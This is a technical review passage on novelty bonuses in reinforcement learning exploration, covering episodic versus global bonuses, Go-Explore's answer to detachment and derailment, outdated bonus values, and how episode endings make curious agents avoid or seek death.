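An episodic bonus can fail when the map stays the same in every episode. Suppose there are several corridors, only one leads to a reward, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so an agent that has learned to walk down the wrong one can keep doing so without losing any bonus. A global bonus would fade in that corridor, and the agent would move on to the next. In a MiniHack task like this with a single map, the agent averaged 0.96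 with the global bonus and 0.10 with the episodic bonus.

Which bonus works better depends on what the bonuses count as well as on the number of maps. When they counted text messages instead of positions, the global bonus scored 0.99 in the lava task with unlimited maps, against 0.59 for the episodic one. A message that a door has opened indicates progress on every map. Henaff and colleagues conclude that a global bonus works when the same features are valuable from one episode to the next, and that an episodic bonus is better when their value changes a lot.

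They also multiplied the two bonuses:

r_bonus = 1/√N if this is the first visit in the episode, and 0 otherwise

where N counts visits over the whole of training. This product scored at least 0.83 in all four tasks where they tried it. On 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's or NovelD's improved on E3B alone, but adding them didn't. Henaff and colleagues suggest that in a sum the episodic part gradually takes over, because it starts afresh in each episode while the global part shrinks. The product isn't always the best choice. It did worse than E3B alone in Habitat, a simulator of realistic houses, and slightly worse than RND alone in Montezuma's Revenge.

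The product also helps with a television that has a limited number of pictures. Suppose it shows 30 pictures at random, and only the first viewing of each picture in an episode earns a bonus of 1. The agent needs about 120 presses on average to see all 30, and then it has no reason to stay. But it can collect the same 30 points again in every episode. With the product, a picture it has seen 10,000 times earns only 0.01.

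With an episodic bonus, whether a room earns a reward depends on where the agent has already been in the episode, which the current image may not show. *Never Give Up* therefore gives the policy its own memory and includes the latest bonus in the policy's input. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes the bonus and the policy's memory as structurally coupled for this reason.

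### Temporal distance and random transitions

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, replaced the yes-or-no question of reachability with a continuous distance. Their method is the one *Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls EDT, although its creators abbreviate it ETD. Let p(y | x) be the probability of finding the agent in state y at a random later moment if it starts in x, with distant moments given less weight by a discount factor γ. The distance is

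d(x, y) = log [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ]

and the bonus is the smallest distance from any state in the episode's memory to the current one. A network learns these distances by distinguishing pairs of states from the same stretch of experience from pairs matched at random.

EDT did best in eight difficult MiniGrid tasks. In the hardest, it needed about half as much experience as NovelD. When Jiang and colleagues added mild random noise to every observation, NovelD failed completely, E3B worked reasonably well, and EDT did best. They argue that temporal distance reduces the noisy-TV problem because it doesn't depend on how a state looks. But the noise was the same everywhere, so the agent had nothing to gain by seeking it out.

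In the noisy-digit test of *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, EDT's bonus stayed higher for random pairs than for repeated ones. The definition of distance suggests why. If the agent always reaches y after exactly k steps, the distance is k · log(1/γ), which grows with the number of steps as intended. But suppose a television shows one of M equally likely pictures at every step. The distance from one picture to another is then

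log(1 + M(1 − γ)/γ)

With γ = 0.99 and 30 possible pictures, the formula puts a new picture as far away as a place 26 steps off, even though the picture appeared after one step. With 10,000 pictures, the distance rises to 460 steps. The formula treats an unlikely outcome as a distant one, so greater variety earns a larger bonus. In the digit test, each random digit is one of thousands of possible images and so counts as distant, while the repeated zero is at distance 0 from itself.

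Savinov and colleagues' comparator avoids this problem because it estimates whether two observations that occurred were close together, however unlikely the second was. EDT's network might also learn to treat all the random pictures as similar, which would reduce their distances. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* suggests that methods of this type need a large and varied memory before they can escape noise.

A related bonus did better in a simpler test. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also bases its bonus on a learned measure of which states occur close together in time, and its agent covered every state of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. The noise was confined to that region, so the agent could walk away from it.

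## Why do curious agents abandon promising areas or fail to get back to them?

Curious agents abandon promising areas when they drift elsewhere, forget the way back, and find too little bonus left along the route to relearn it. They fail to get back to places they know when their own random actions interrupt the trip. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) named the first problem detachment and the second derailment in *Go-Explore*, and suggested that both were major reasons why agents with bonuses did badly in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

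Abandoning a promising area and failing to get back to it are both mainly failures of learning. The unexplored area still offers a bonus, so an agent that remembered the way and controlled its actions would usually go back.

### How an agent loses a frontier

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate detachment with an agent that starts every episode between two mazes. It happens to enter the west maze first and follows the bonus to explore half of it. Then a chance variation in its behaviour takes it into the east maze, which also offers plenty of bonus, and it explores all of that maze. By then, its policy network has trained on the east maze for so long that the agent can probably no longer retrace its route through the west one. Researchers call this loss of old skills during new training catastrophic forgetting.

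The agent doesn't simply learn the route again because its earlier visits have used up most of the bonus along it. Suppose the frontier is 50 steps into the west maze, 50 unvisited places lie beyond it, and the bonus is 1/√n. On the first trip, every step forward immediately earned a bonus of 1. After 400 visits to each place on the route, each step earns only 0.05. With γ = 0.99, an agent that knows the way can still expect a discounted bonus of about 24 from the unvisited places. But an agent that has forgotten the way gets none of this until it completes all 50 steps, and the small bonuses along the route give it little guidance.

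The agent could also store its old experience and keep training on it. Ecoffet and colleagues agree this would prevent detachment in theory. But the store would have to be large enough to keep data about the abandoned frontier until the agent needed it, and very large stores can make training unstable.

### What happens if the bonus grows back?

If the bonus slowly returned, the agent would have a reason to relearn the west maze, but it would have to start again from the entrance because it wouldn't remember what it had learned. The bonus in the east maze would recover too, and chance could again lead the agent away before it passed its old frontier. Ecoffet and colleagues argue, without testing it experimentally, that this cycle could repeat indefinitely. Whether it does depends on whether the agent gets further each time. A bonus that returns can still be useful, since Never Give Up explored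 well with an episodic bonus that resets every episode.

An ordinary count-based bonus can cause a similar cycle even though it doesn't grow back. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes several corridors that start at the same place, two of them long. The agent uses up most of the bonus in the longest corridor and moves to the second longest. As the visit counts there catch up, the bonus in the longest corridor becomes relatively large again and the agent returns to it. By then, the policy has trained so much on these two corridors that it may not enter a third for a very long time.

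RND's bonus can also grow back by accident because its predictor forgets. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) tracked the bonus for one recorded episode of the Atari game Jamesbond, at moments when the character was about to die. The bonus fell between 20 million and 60 million frames of training but had risen again by 100 million. This rewarded the agent for approaching familiar deaths rather than for returning to promising areas it had abandoned.

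### How random actions derail an agent

The bonus draws an agent back to places it has rarely visited, but the agent first finds those places through random variations in its behaviour, such as an occasional random action. This undirected noise, known as dithering, can later stop the agent from returning to them.

In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it thinks best. Suppose a path needs 100 exact steps and any random action ruins the attempt. With ε = 5%, the agent completes the path with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

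A lower ε helps the agent reach the end of the path, but the agent then explores little once it is there. Suppose going further takes three particular moves in a row, each out of four available, and the agent would make them only by chance. The table shows how often it would succeed.

| Random actions | Completes the path | Then makes the three moves | Does both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% throughout | 0.003% | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 2.4 billion |
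| 5% throughout | 0.6% | 1 in 512,000 | 1 in 86 million |
| 3% throughout | 4.8% | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 50 million |
| 1% throughout | 37% | 1 in 64 million | 1 in 175 million |
| None on the path, then 100% | 100% | 1 in 64 | 1 in 64 |

Even at the best constant rate, about 3%, the agent is hundreds of thousands of times less likely to succeed than if it returned first and then explored. On real paths, an agent can usually make some mistakes and still succeed, so the difference is often smaller.

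Designers often anneal ε, starting with a high value and lowering it during training. The agent then explores a lot near the start of the environment. But by the time ε is low enough for the agent to reach a distant place reliably, the agent hardly explores when it gets there.

Other agents, including those trained with PPO, sample each action from the probabilities that the policy network outputs. Ideally, the network would be confident in familiar places and uncertain in new ones. But neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, as Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) point out in *First return, then explore*. Designers therefore add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across its actions. The bonus has the same weight everywhere, so the agent makes mistakes on the way back to the frontier if the weight is large, and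 explores too little once it gets there if the weight is small.

### Return first, then explore

Go-Explore, the method that Ecoffet and colleagues designed against both problems, separates returning from exploring. Its exploration phase repeats these steps:

1. Choose a cell from an archive. A cell is a group of similar game states, and the archive stores a way of reaching each cell found so far.
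2. Return to that cell without exploring. The standard version does this by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions. In Atari games, the agent takes 100 of them and repeats its previous action 95% of the time, so that it keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent has found a shorter or higher-scoring path to a known cell, replace the old path.

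The archive prevents detachment because the agent can't forget a cell that is in it. Returning without random actions prevents derailment. In the Atari experiments, the chance of choosing a cell was proportional to

W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of exploration steps that had visited the cell. This is almost the same formula as a count-based bonus, but here it decides where the agent starts exploring, not what reward it receives.

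The simplest cells are shrunken images. The 2019 version reduced each frame to 11 by 8 grey pixels with a few levels of brightness, so frames that looked alike fell into the same cell. The 2021 version adjusts the size and brightness levels automatically by maximising

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells that a sample of recent frames would fill, T is the target number, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread across the cells. The method treats different places as the same if there are too few cells, and the archive becomes too large to search if there are too many.

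The exploration phase produces sequences of actions that may fail if anything in the game changes. The second phase, robustification, uses the best sequences as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with sticky actions. The agent starts near the end of a demonstration and practises until it matches the recorded score. The algorithm then keeps moving the starting point earlier until the agent can play from the beginning.

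The table lists the mean scores that Ecoffet and colleagues reported in 2021, all from tests with sticky actions. The earlier results exclude scores from games played without sticky actions, such as Never Give Up's score in Pitfall. The hand-chosen cells record the character's room and position. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also record the level and the keys held.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
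|---|---:|---:|
| Best earlier result | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, image cells | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells | 97,728 | 20,093 |

With image cells, Go-Explore used 2 billion frames of exploration to produce the demonstrations and another 10 billion for robustification. Its scores were far above earlier ones, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from preventing detachment or derailment, because Go-Explore differs from a bonus-driven agent in many ways.

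### Has anyone observed detachment?

The 2019 paper labels its two-maze example hypothetical. Two later experiments come closer to testing it.

*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) tests agents on a task with two long chains of states. The agent's first action decides which chain it enters. At each later step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end, and the correct one carries a small penalty. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, so the agent has to explore both to know which is better. PPO with an RND bonus found the better reward in 40% to 75% of 20 runs, depending on chain length. A map of the agent's visits during one run shows that it reached the end of one chain and then neglected the other.

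The task reward could also explain what the researchers describe as forgetting. An agent that has found a reward of 2 has a good reason to keep collecting it, even if it remembers the other chain perfectly. It may also never have gone far enough along the other chain to have a frontier it could forget.

The paper's own method, PC-PG, succeeded in every run. It keeps a collection of earlier policies, starts new exploration from the places they reach, and gives a bonus for states that the collection as a whole covers poorly. Like Go-Explore's archive, the collection lets the agent return to places it has already reached, but it stores policies instead of game states.

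Zhang and colleagues removed the task reward and gave the agent four corridors with lengths of 40, 10, 30 and 10. Over four runs, an agent with a count-based bonus visited them an average of about 66,000, 8,000, 23,000 and 13,000 times. How it split its visits varied greatly between runs, which the researchers attribute to the random starting weights of its network. Their own method, BeBold, is an early version of NovelD that rewards moves from familiar places to less familiar ones. An agent using it visited each corridor between 25,000 and 29,000 times.

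This is better evidence that the bonus itself can lead to lopsided exploration. But visit totals don't show whether an agent reached a frontier, left it and then couldn't find it again. A direct test would follow one frontier over time and check that a bonus remained there and that the policy could no longer reach it. Detachment is a plausible explanation for some failures, but these experiments don't isolate it.

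### Does the grasping task isolate derailment?

The most direct evidence for derailment comes from an experiment with a simulated robot arm in the 2021 paper. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. It received a task reward only for success. Go-Explore's exploration phase found a solution for every shelf in every run within 20 million frames. PPO with a count-based bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore but never found a solution in 2 billion frames.

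To find out where the bonus-driven agent got stuck, the researchers compared how often it touched the object with one side of its gripper ("touch") and with both sides ("grasp") in 20 runs. The agent discovered both in every run, but in 18 runs it reached "grasp" at most a tenth as often as "touch". In one of the other two runs, it never lifted the object, and in the other it lifted the object less than a tenth as often as it grasped it. Grasping often had one of the highest bonuses available, so a lack of incentive doesn't easily explain why the agent repeated it so rarely.

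The counts show that the agent had trouble getting back to a grasp, but they don't show that random actions were the cause. The agent may have made too few successful grasps to learn the movement, in which case it would have failed even without randomness in its actions. Running the trained policy with that randomness switched off would help separate the two explanations. If the arm then grasped reliably, the randomness would be the cause.

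Go-Explore's success doesn't settle the matter either, because restoring a saved state in which the arm already holds the object avoids both the noise and the need to learn how to grasp. Ecoffet and colleagues call some of the count differences "possible derailment", which fits the evidence.

### Restored states and hand-chosen cells

One objection to Go-Explore is that restoring a simulator makes exploration much easier than it would be for a robot in the real world. The original paper acknowledges a debate over whether reinforcement learning research should allow it. In a deterministic environment, the agent can replay its stored actions instead, but this takes time. *TopoExplore* (2026), a variant that also considers where unexplored pockets lie, includes this time in its analysis. If an episode lasts 300 steps and the chosen cell is 250 steps away, only 50 steps remain for exploring.

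Restoring states can also produce solutions that depend on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a busy road. If it can save its progress after every lucky gap in the traffic, it will eventually get across, but there may be no policy that can repeat the crossing safely. A longer route over a bridge would be more reliable, but the archive would replace it with the shorter path.

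Policy-based Go-Explore trains a policy to return to places it has already reached, so it doesn't need to restore saved states. The policy follows a stored path one cell at a time, with each cell as a goal and a reward for reaching it. The algorithm makes the policy's actions more random only when the agent is taking too long to reach its goal, so most of the return trip stays precise. It uses sticky actions throughout training.

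Once the agent has arrived, it explores by taking random actions or by giving its policy new goals. Pursuing new goals led the agent to discover about four times as many cells as random actions did. The agent also found about twice as many new cells on the way back as it did through random actions after arriving, so returning and exploring are less separate in practice than the method's slogan suggests.

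The other objection is that the designer does part of the exploring by choosing what counts as a new cell. In Montezuma's Revenge, hand-chosen cells raised the score about fortyfold. The robot experiment partly answers this objection, because the bonus-driven agent had the same cells and still failed. So do the image cells, which need no knowledge of the particular game. But the Atari agent with image cells restored simulator states, and the policy-based agent used hand-chosen cells, so neither result answers both objections.

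### Does exploring after the return matter?

The Go-Explore experiments compared whole algorithms, so they did not isolate the effect of exploring after the agent returns to a place. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested this effect separately in *When to Go, and When to Explore*, using three small MiniGrid environments. Their agent chose a place it had visited before, travelled there, and then either ended the episode or continued with random actions, which they call post-exploration. Agents that used post-exploration became better at reaching places throughout all three environments.

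In a grid with four rooms, the researchers also varied ε on the way to the goal. Post-exploration had a much larger effect than ε, except when ε was 1 and the agent could hardly reach its goal. This supports exploring after the return, but it is a weak test of derailment because the grid is small and an agent there can usually correct a wrong step, unlike one that needs 100 exact steps.

The agent doesn't have to explore every time it returns to a goal. Yang, Moerland and colleagues set the probability of exploring after a return to (1/n)^β, where n is the number of visits to the goal. With β = 0.05, the probability is still 79% at 100 visits, and this setting did slightly better than always exploring. With β = 1, the probability at 100 visits is 1%, and performance suffered.

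In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) extended the test to a simulated robot arm and a continuous maze, with neural networks instead of tables. Post-exploration helped in both tasks, but only in the middle of training. At first the agent could not reach its goals, so it could not explore from them. By the end, even the agent without post-exploration had covered the whole space.

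### Letting a foundation model choose

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) replaces the hand-written rules with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The model picks the most promising state from a numbered list of archived states, chooses actions from there, and decides whether each new state is interesting enough to keep. The designer no longer has to write a formula for each environment, but the agent must still be able to return to stored states.

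The foundation model's judgement is also a new source of error. If it overlooks an unusual but important state, that state may never enter the archive, and the agent could lose a frontier much as before. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) calls Intelligent Go-Explore's notion of a "promising" state ill-defined. Its own method, GLoW, has a language model choose states using a more explicit estimate of their value. But its outline of the Go-Explore family, including GLoW, still uses a domain-specific test to decide which new states to archive.

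## What happens to learned values when the bonus fades?

When a bonus fades, the values that the agent learned from it are too high, so the agent keeps returning to states that no longer give much reward. Values can also be too low, because a new bonus can take so long to affect the values of earlier states that it fades before the agent learns to pursue it.

### A reward that depends on the past

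Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the reward for a given state and action follows a fixed rule. A novelty bonus breaks this assumption because it depends on what the agent has done before. A count-based bonus falls with every visit, and the ICM and RND bonuses change because the networks that compute them keep training. When Henaff and colleagues tracked a global bonus during training, it started high, fell rapidly and then declined more slowly.

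*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) compares a fading novelty bonus to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. If an agent can't tell which kind of step it is on, the reward seems to change for no reason, and no fixed rule for choosing actions from observations can be the best policy. With a novelty bonus, the agent can't see the visit counts that determine the reward.

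An agent with a model of its environment can recalculate future bonuses at every step. An agent without a model can't do this, as *DORA The Explorer* (2018) points out, and has to correct its values gradually from experience.

### A value that stays too high

Suppose an action leads from a state back to the same state and pays a bonus of 1 each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent learns that staying there is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The bonus then drops to 0.1, so the true value is now 1. A standard update is

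V ← V + α(r + γV − V)

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, each update removes only 1% of the error:

error after k updates = 9 × 0.99ᵏ

The error takes 219 updates to fall below 1. Until then, the agent prefers this state to an alternative whose true value is 2. If it makes one update per visit, it has to return about 219 times before that preference changes.

Correction is slow because most of the target, r + γV, comes from the old estimate. If the action ended the episode, the target would be the bonus alone, and the same ninefold reduction in error would take 21 updates. If the action led back to the same state, with γ = 0.99, the reduction would take about 2,200 updates.

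In practice, bonuses usually fade gradually, but the agent's value estimate can still be too high from the start. If the bonus on the nth visit is 1/√n and the discount factor is 0.9, staying in the state from the first visit onwards is worth about 4.5, because the bonus shrinks with each visit. An agent that expects the first bonus to continue would value it at 10.

Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. If the policy changes only between episodes, the agent can go to the state it rates most novel and stay there for the rest of the episode. Some algorithms update during an episode, but usually too little to change the agent's behaviour.

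A 2017 thesis, *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, reports an Atari agent that repeated a single action for long periods. The fading bonus eventually ended the repetition, as intended, but only after a very large number of episodes, because each update changed the action's estimated value so little. The agent had overestimated that value because its early predictions were erratic, so the case is evidence that correction can be slow but doesn't show that a faded bonus caused the error.

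### A new bonus that spreads too slowly

Suppose a new bonus appears at the end of a ten-step corridor, and the agent updates each state's value from the next state as it walks. The first trip changes only the value of the last step, and each further trip carries the change one step back. The value at the entrance doesn't change until the tenth trip, when the bonus has fallen to 1/√10, or about 0.32. With a learning rate of 0.1, that first change is less than a billionth of the original bonus. The agent has to make all ten trips by chance or for some other reward.

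One remedy is a mixed Monte Carlo update, which blends the one-step target with the total reward the agent went on to collect. After a single trip, a bonus at the end of the corridor affects every earlier step. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that this update greatly helped exploration in games with very sparse rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge. The update also spreads the task reward faster, so the improvement may not come entirely from the bonus. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes another remedy, in which a learned model of the environment spreads changes in the bonus to other states.

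*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent method, in which the agent learns to predict several random value functions instead of the random outputs that RND uses. Part of its error in one state comes from its error in the next, so an unfamiliar state can raise the bonus in the states that lead to it.

### Old bonuses in stored experience

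Many agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. If they store each bonus at its original value, the buffer mixes bonuses from different stages of training. Parr (2022) points out in *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* that two identical experiences can then carry very different rewards, and no value estimate can match both.

Old bonuses can reverse an agent's preferences. Suppose the nth visit to a room earns a bonus of 1/√n. The agent has visited room A 100 times, all recently, and the buffer holds every visit, so the stored bonuses average about 0.19. It has visited room B only 50 times, but the buffer holds just the last ten visits, whose bonuses average about 0.15. The next visit would earn a bonus of 0.14 in B and 0.10 in A, yet the stored data make A look better. More training on the same buffer doesn't correct this.

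The agent can instead recompute each bonus when it trains on the experience. This is easy with a table of counts but harder with RND, because every stored error depends on the latest predictor and the usual scaling depends on the spread of all those errors. Parr's method pauses every 10,000 training steps, retrains the predictor from scratch on the buffer, and recomputes the bonuses and value targets for about a million experiences, although only 40,000 are new.

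Retraining can distort the bonus. *Combining Experience Replay with Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2019) replays mostly uncommon states, and warns that training RND on those states would lower their bonuses even though the agent hadn't visited them again.

Parr's agent took an average of 30.9 million frames to consistently score 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while Burda and colleagues' original RND agent took about 217 million. But Parr's agent also used a different learning algorithm and refreshed more than the bonuses, so the comparison doesn't show how much refreshing the bonuses helped.

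### Normalising the bonus

RND divides its bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation. If all the bonuses fall together from 1 to 0.1, the scaled bonuses stay about the same, and so do the correct values. If only one room's bonus falls, that room's learned value is still out of date despite the scaling.

Never Give Up also normalises its lifelong RND error. The version described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) subtracts the error's running mean, then divides by the standard deviation.

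Scaling can also change a bonus when the error stays the same. If a room's error stays at 0.1 while the running standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, RND's scaled bonus for that room rises from 0.1 to 1. Normalisation therefore keeps the typical bonus at a steady size, but the agent's reward function still changes.

### Showing the agent its visit counts

Stationary Objectives for Exploration (SOFE), a method from Creus Castanyer and colleagues, gives the agent the information that determines its bonus as an extra input. For a count-based bonus, this is the table of visit counts for the whole map. For E3B, it is the matrix C that summarises the features seen in the episode, or only the diagonal of C. A separate network extracts features from this information, and the policy uses them together with the ordinary observation.

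The bonus is then a fixed function of the input. The agent can learn one value for an unvisited room and another for the same room after 100 visits, so it doesn't have to unlearn the first. It can also learn how quickly the bonus will fade. The drawback is a much larger set of possible inputs, and the method relies on the network to generalise across them.

In one maze, the agent needed 75 coordinated actions to reach the only task reward, and agents without a bonus never found it. PPO and A2C came close to the best possible result only with SOFE, even though ordinary count-based agents received the same bonus. SOFE also helped a version of PPO with its own memory, which could in principle have learned to count. Adding SOFE to E3B made little difference to whether agents solved a MiniHack task that E3B could already solve. But in Procgen-Maze, where each maze looks different, E3B agents reached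 the goal consistently only with SOFE.

These results don't show that a fixed reward function caused the improvement, because the counts also give the agent a map of where it hasn't been. In another test, the researchers altered the counts so that every place except one appeared visited, and trained agents headed straight for the remaining place. This suggests that SOFE may help by improving navigation as well as by preventing outdated values.

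Later methods give agents other information about a changing reward. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) rewards exploration where the task's value estimates have large errors, and gives the exploring part of the agent a summary of those estimates. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, along with a memory of their history. The agents earn a reward when an action runs new program code. Code counts as new only once in a session, so an agent can't earn more by cycling through the same screens.

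### Training a separate policy for the task

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) trains two policies. The exploration policy learns from the task reward plus the bonus and collects all the data. The exploitation policy, which is the one deployed, learns from the same data but uses only the task reward. A stale bonus can still misdirect exploration, but it doesn't enter the deployed policy's values.

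Schäfer and colleagues tested this in DeepSea, a grid where the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. The agent reaches the reward of 1 only by going right every time, and each move right carries a small penalty. In a 30-by-30 grid, random play succeeds about once in a billion episodes. They also built a hallway where the agent earns more by stopping at a goal than by exploring beyond it.

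In the smallest DeepSea grid, two of the three decoupled methods worked well at almost every bonus weight from 0.01 to 100, while the ordinary agents were more sensitive to the weight. In the hallway, no method learned much at very small or very large weights. In some harder tasks, decoupled agents needed up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents to reach high returns.

The table compares average returns in DeepSea for agents that all use count-based bonuses. The DQN algorithm learns the value of each action from a replay buffer.

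| Method | 10 × 10 | 14 × 14 | 20 × 20 | 24 × 24 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A2C | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Decoupled A2C | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Decoupled DQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| SOFE with A2C | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| SOFE with DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

SOFE with DQN did best in the two largest grids. But in the 14-by-14 and 20-by-20 grids, ordinary A2C beat both A2C versions meant to improve on it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE only with Decoupled RL in this task, so their results don't show how much of the DQN version's advantage came from DQN itself. The SOFE results also come from a separate study with its own settings, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

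A drawback of decoupling is that the exploitation policy learns from actions that another policy chose. Decoupled DQN can use such data without correction, but decoupled A2C and PPO have to reweight it by how likely each policy was to choose those actions. In the 14-by-14 grid, these weights became unstable for decoupled A2C, and some drops in performance coincided with the instability. Penalising differences between the two policies made the returns steadier.

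### Outdated values or a badly chosen bonus?

Whitney and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that slow adaptation hurts exploration. In a 40-by-40 grid without task rewards, an agent with a count-based bonus covered the grid faster than random play, but more slowly than one with the same bonus and a faster-adapting policy. The faster version recomputed old bonuses, but it also used a higher learning rate, made more updates and gave optimistic values to rarely tried actions. The experiment supports the general explanation, but it doesn't show how much the old bonuses slowed exploration.

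Even an up-to-date bonus can pull a policy away from the task. In another grid test, the researchers started agents with 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy. An agent without a bonus soon learned to go to the goal, while one with a bonus kept exploring. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the same danger in a persistent bonus, which makes the agent optimise a different reward function. Schäfer and colleagues also found that slowly fading bonuses disrupted training. Slow fading should leave values less out of date, so competition with the task reward better explains that disruption.

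Parr's agent failed in another way that fresh bonuses don't fix. It stopped improving at 2,500 points because it couldn't reliably get past a set of laser gates. Getting past the first few gates was new, but the bonus depended more on whether the gates were switched on than on where the player stood. Outdated values also can't explain why the best policies in Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine skip inspection, since that example involves no learning.

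Outdated values are a problem, but the evidence that they cause most of the poor results is weak. A stronger test would change only whether the agent trains on stored or recomputed bonuses, and keep the bonus, the learning algorithm and the number of updates the same.

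## How do episode endings make curious agents avoid death or seek it?

Curious agents avoid death when each step earns them a positive bonus and seek it when each step gives them a negative reward, because most learning algorithms treat everything after the end of an episode as worth zero. This can happen even when the bonus is up to date and the agent's value estimates are correct.

### Why the sign of the bonus matters

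If episodes never end, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step raises the return of every policy by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. But if the agent can end the episode, policies that last longer collect more of the extra reward.

Consider an agent that earns a steady bonus of +0.1 per step and can finish its task for a reward of 5, which ends the episode. If it finishes after k steps, its return is

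10(1 − γᵏ) + 5γᵏ = 10 − 5γᵏ

The longer the agent waits, the closer its return gets to 10, so the best policy is never to finish. With a bonus of −0.1 per step, the return for reaching a goal k steps away is 15γᵏ − 10, which is positive only if k is at most 40. If the goal is further away, or the agent hasn't found it, the best policy is to end the episode at once, for example by walking into lava.

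In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes a deadly action whenever one is available. In their model, death means that the agent receives no more observations, which affects its choices in the same way as a state that gives zero reward forever.

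Bonuses based on visit counts or squared prediction errors are never negative, so they reward the agent for staying alive as well as for finding something new. This reward for survival shrinks as the bonus fades, but normalisation can keep it large.

### When survival looks like curiosity

In many games, players who survive longer score more. In the 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, because the agent must keep returning the ball to prolong the episode. An agent trained on a curiosity bonus may therefore score well only because the bonus is positive. Burda and colleagues write that this problem had been neglected in earlier experiments without task rewards.

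Comparing a curiosity bonus with a constant reward can show how much of the bonus's effect comes from keeping the agent alive. Savinov and colleagues did this with a simulated ant on a floor of varied textures. An episode lasted 1,000 steps but ended early if the ant's body rose or sank too far. With no reward, the ant covered an area of 1.4. A reward of +1 per step made it survive longer, but it hardly moved and covered only 1.7. With the reachability bonus, it covered 5.0. In a second task, which rewarded the ant for getting far from its starting point, it scored 0.45 with the constant reward and 6.53 with the reachability bonus. Survival alone therefore explains little of the bonus's effect.

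Constant rewards can also be effective in adversarial imitation learning. There, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward for behaviour that looks like the expert's. A common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the behaviour came from the expert. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent received about 0.69 at every step and no information about the expert. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop without falling, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score.

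### Removing the end-of-episode signal

Burda and colleagues hid the end of the episode from their agents to separate curiosity from survival. When an ordinary agent dies, it updates its value estimate towards the last reward alone. Their agents also added the discounted value of what came next, which was the start of a new game. This made death an ordinary transition, which the agents had reason to avoid only if the new game offered little curiosity reward.

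The agents still avoided death, because it returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks, so the agent loses the unfamiliar pattern it has created. The bonus itself creates this incentive, but the effect depends on the game. An agent that restarted on a new map after every death would have less reason to stay alive.

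Hiding the signal also doesn't make survival useful for the task. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a curious agent playing Pong against the game's built-in opponent tried to prolong the game rather than win it. When Burda and colleagues had one agent control both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

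Death can also earn the agent a bonus. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over an episode of Montezuma's Revenge and found spikes at several moments when the agent lost a life. Losing one of several lives doesn't restart the game, so the return to familiar ground deters the agent less. This may reduce the penalty for habits such as dancing with skulls, although the researchers did not test that.

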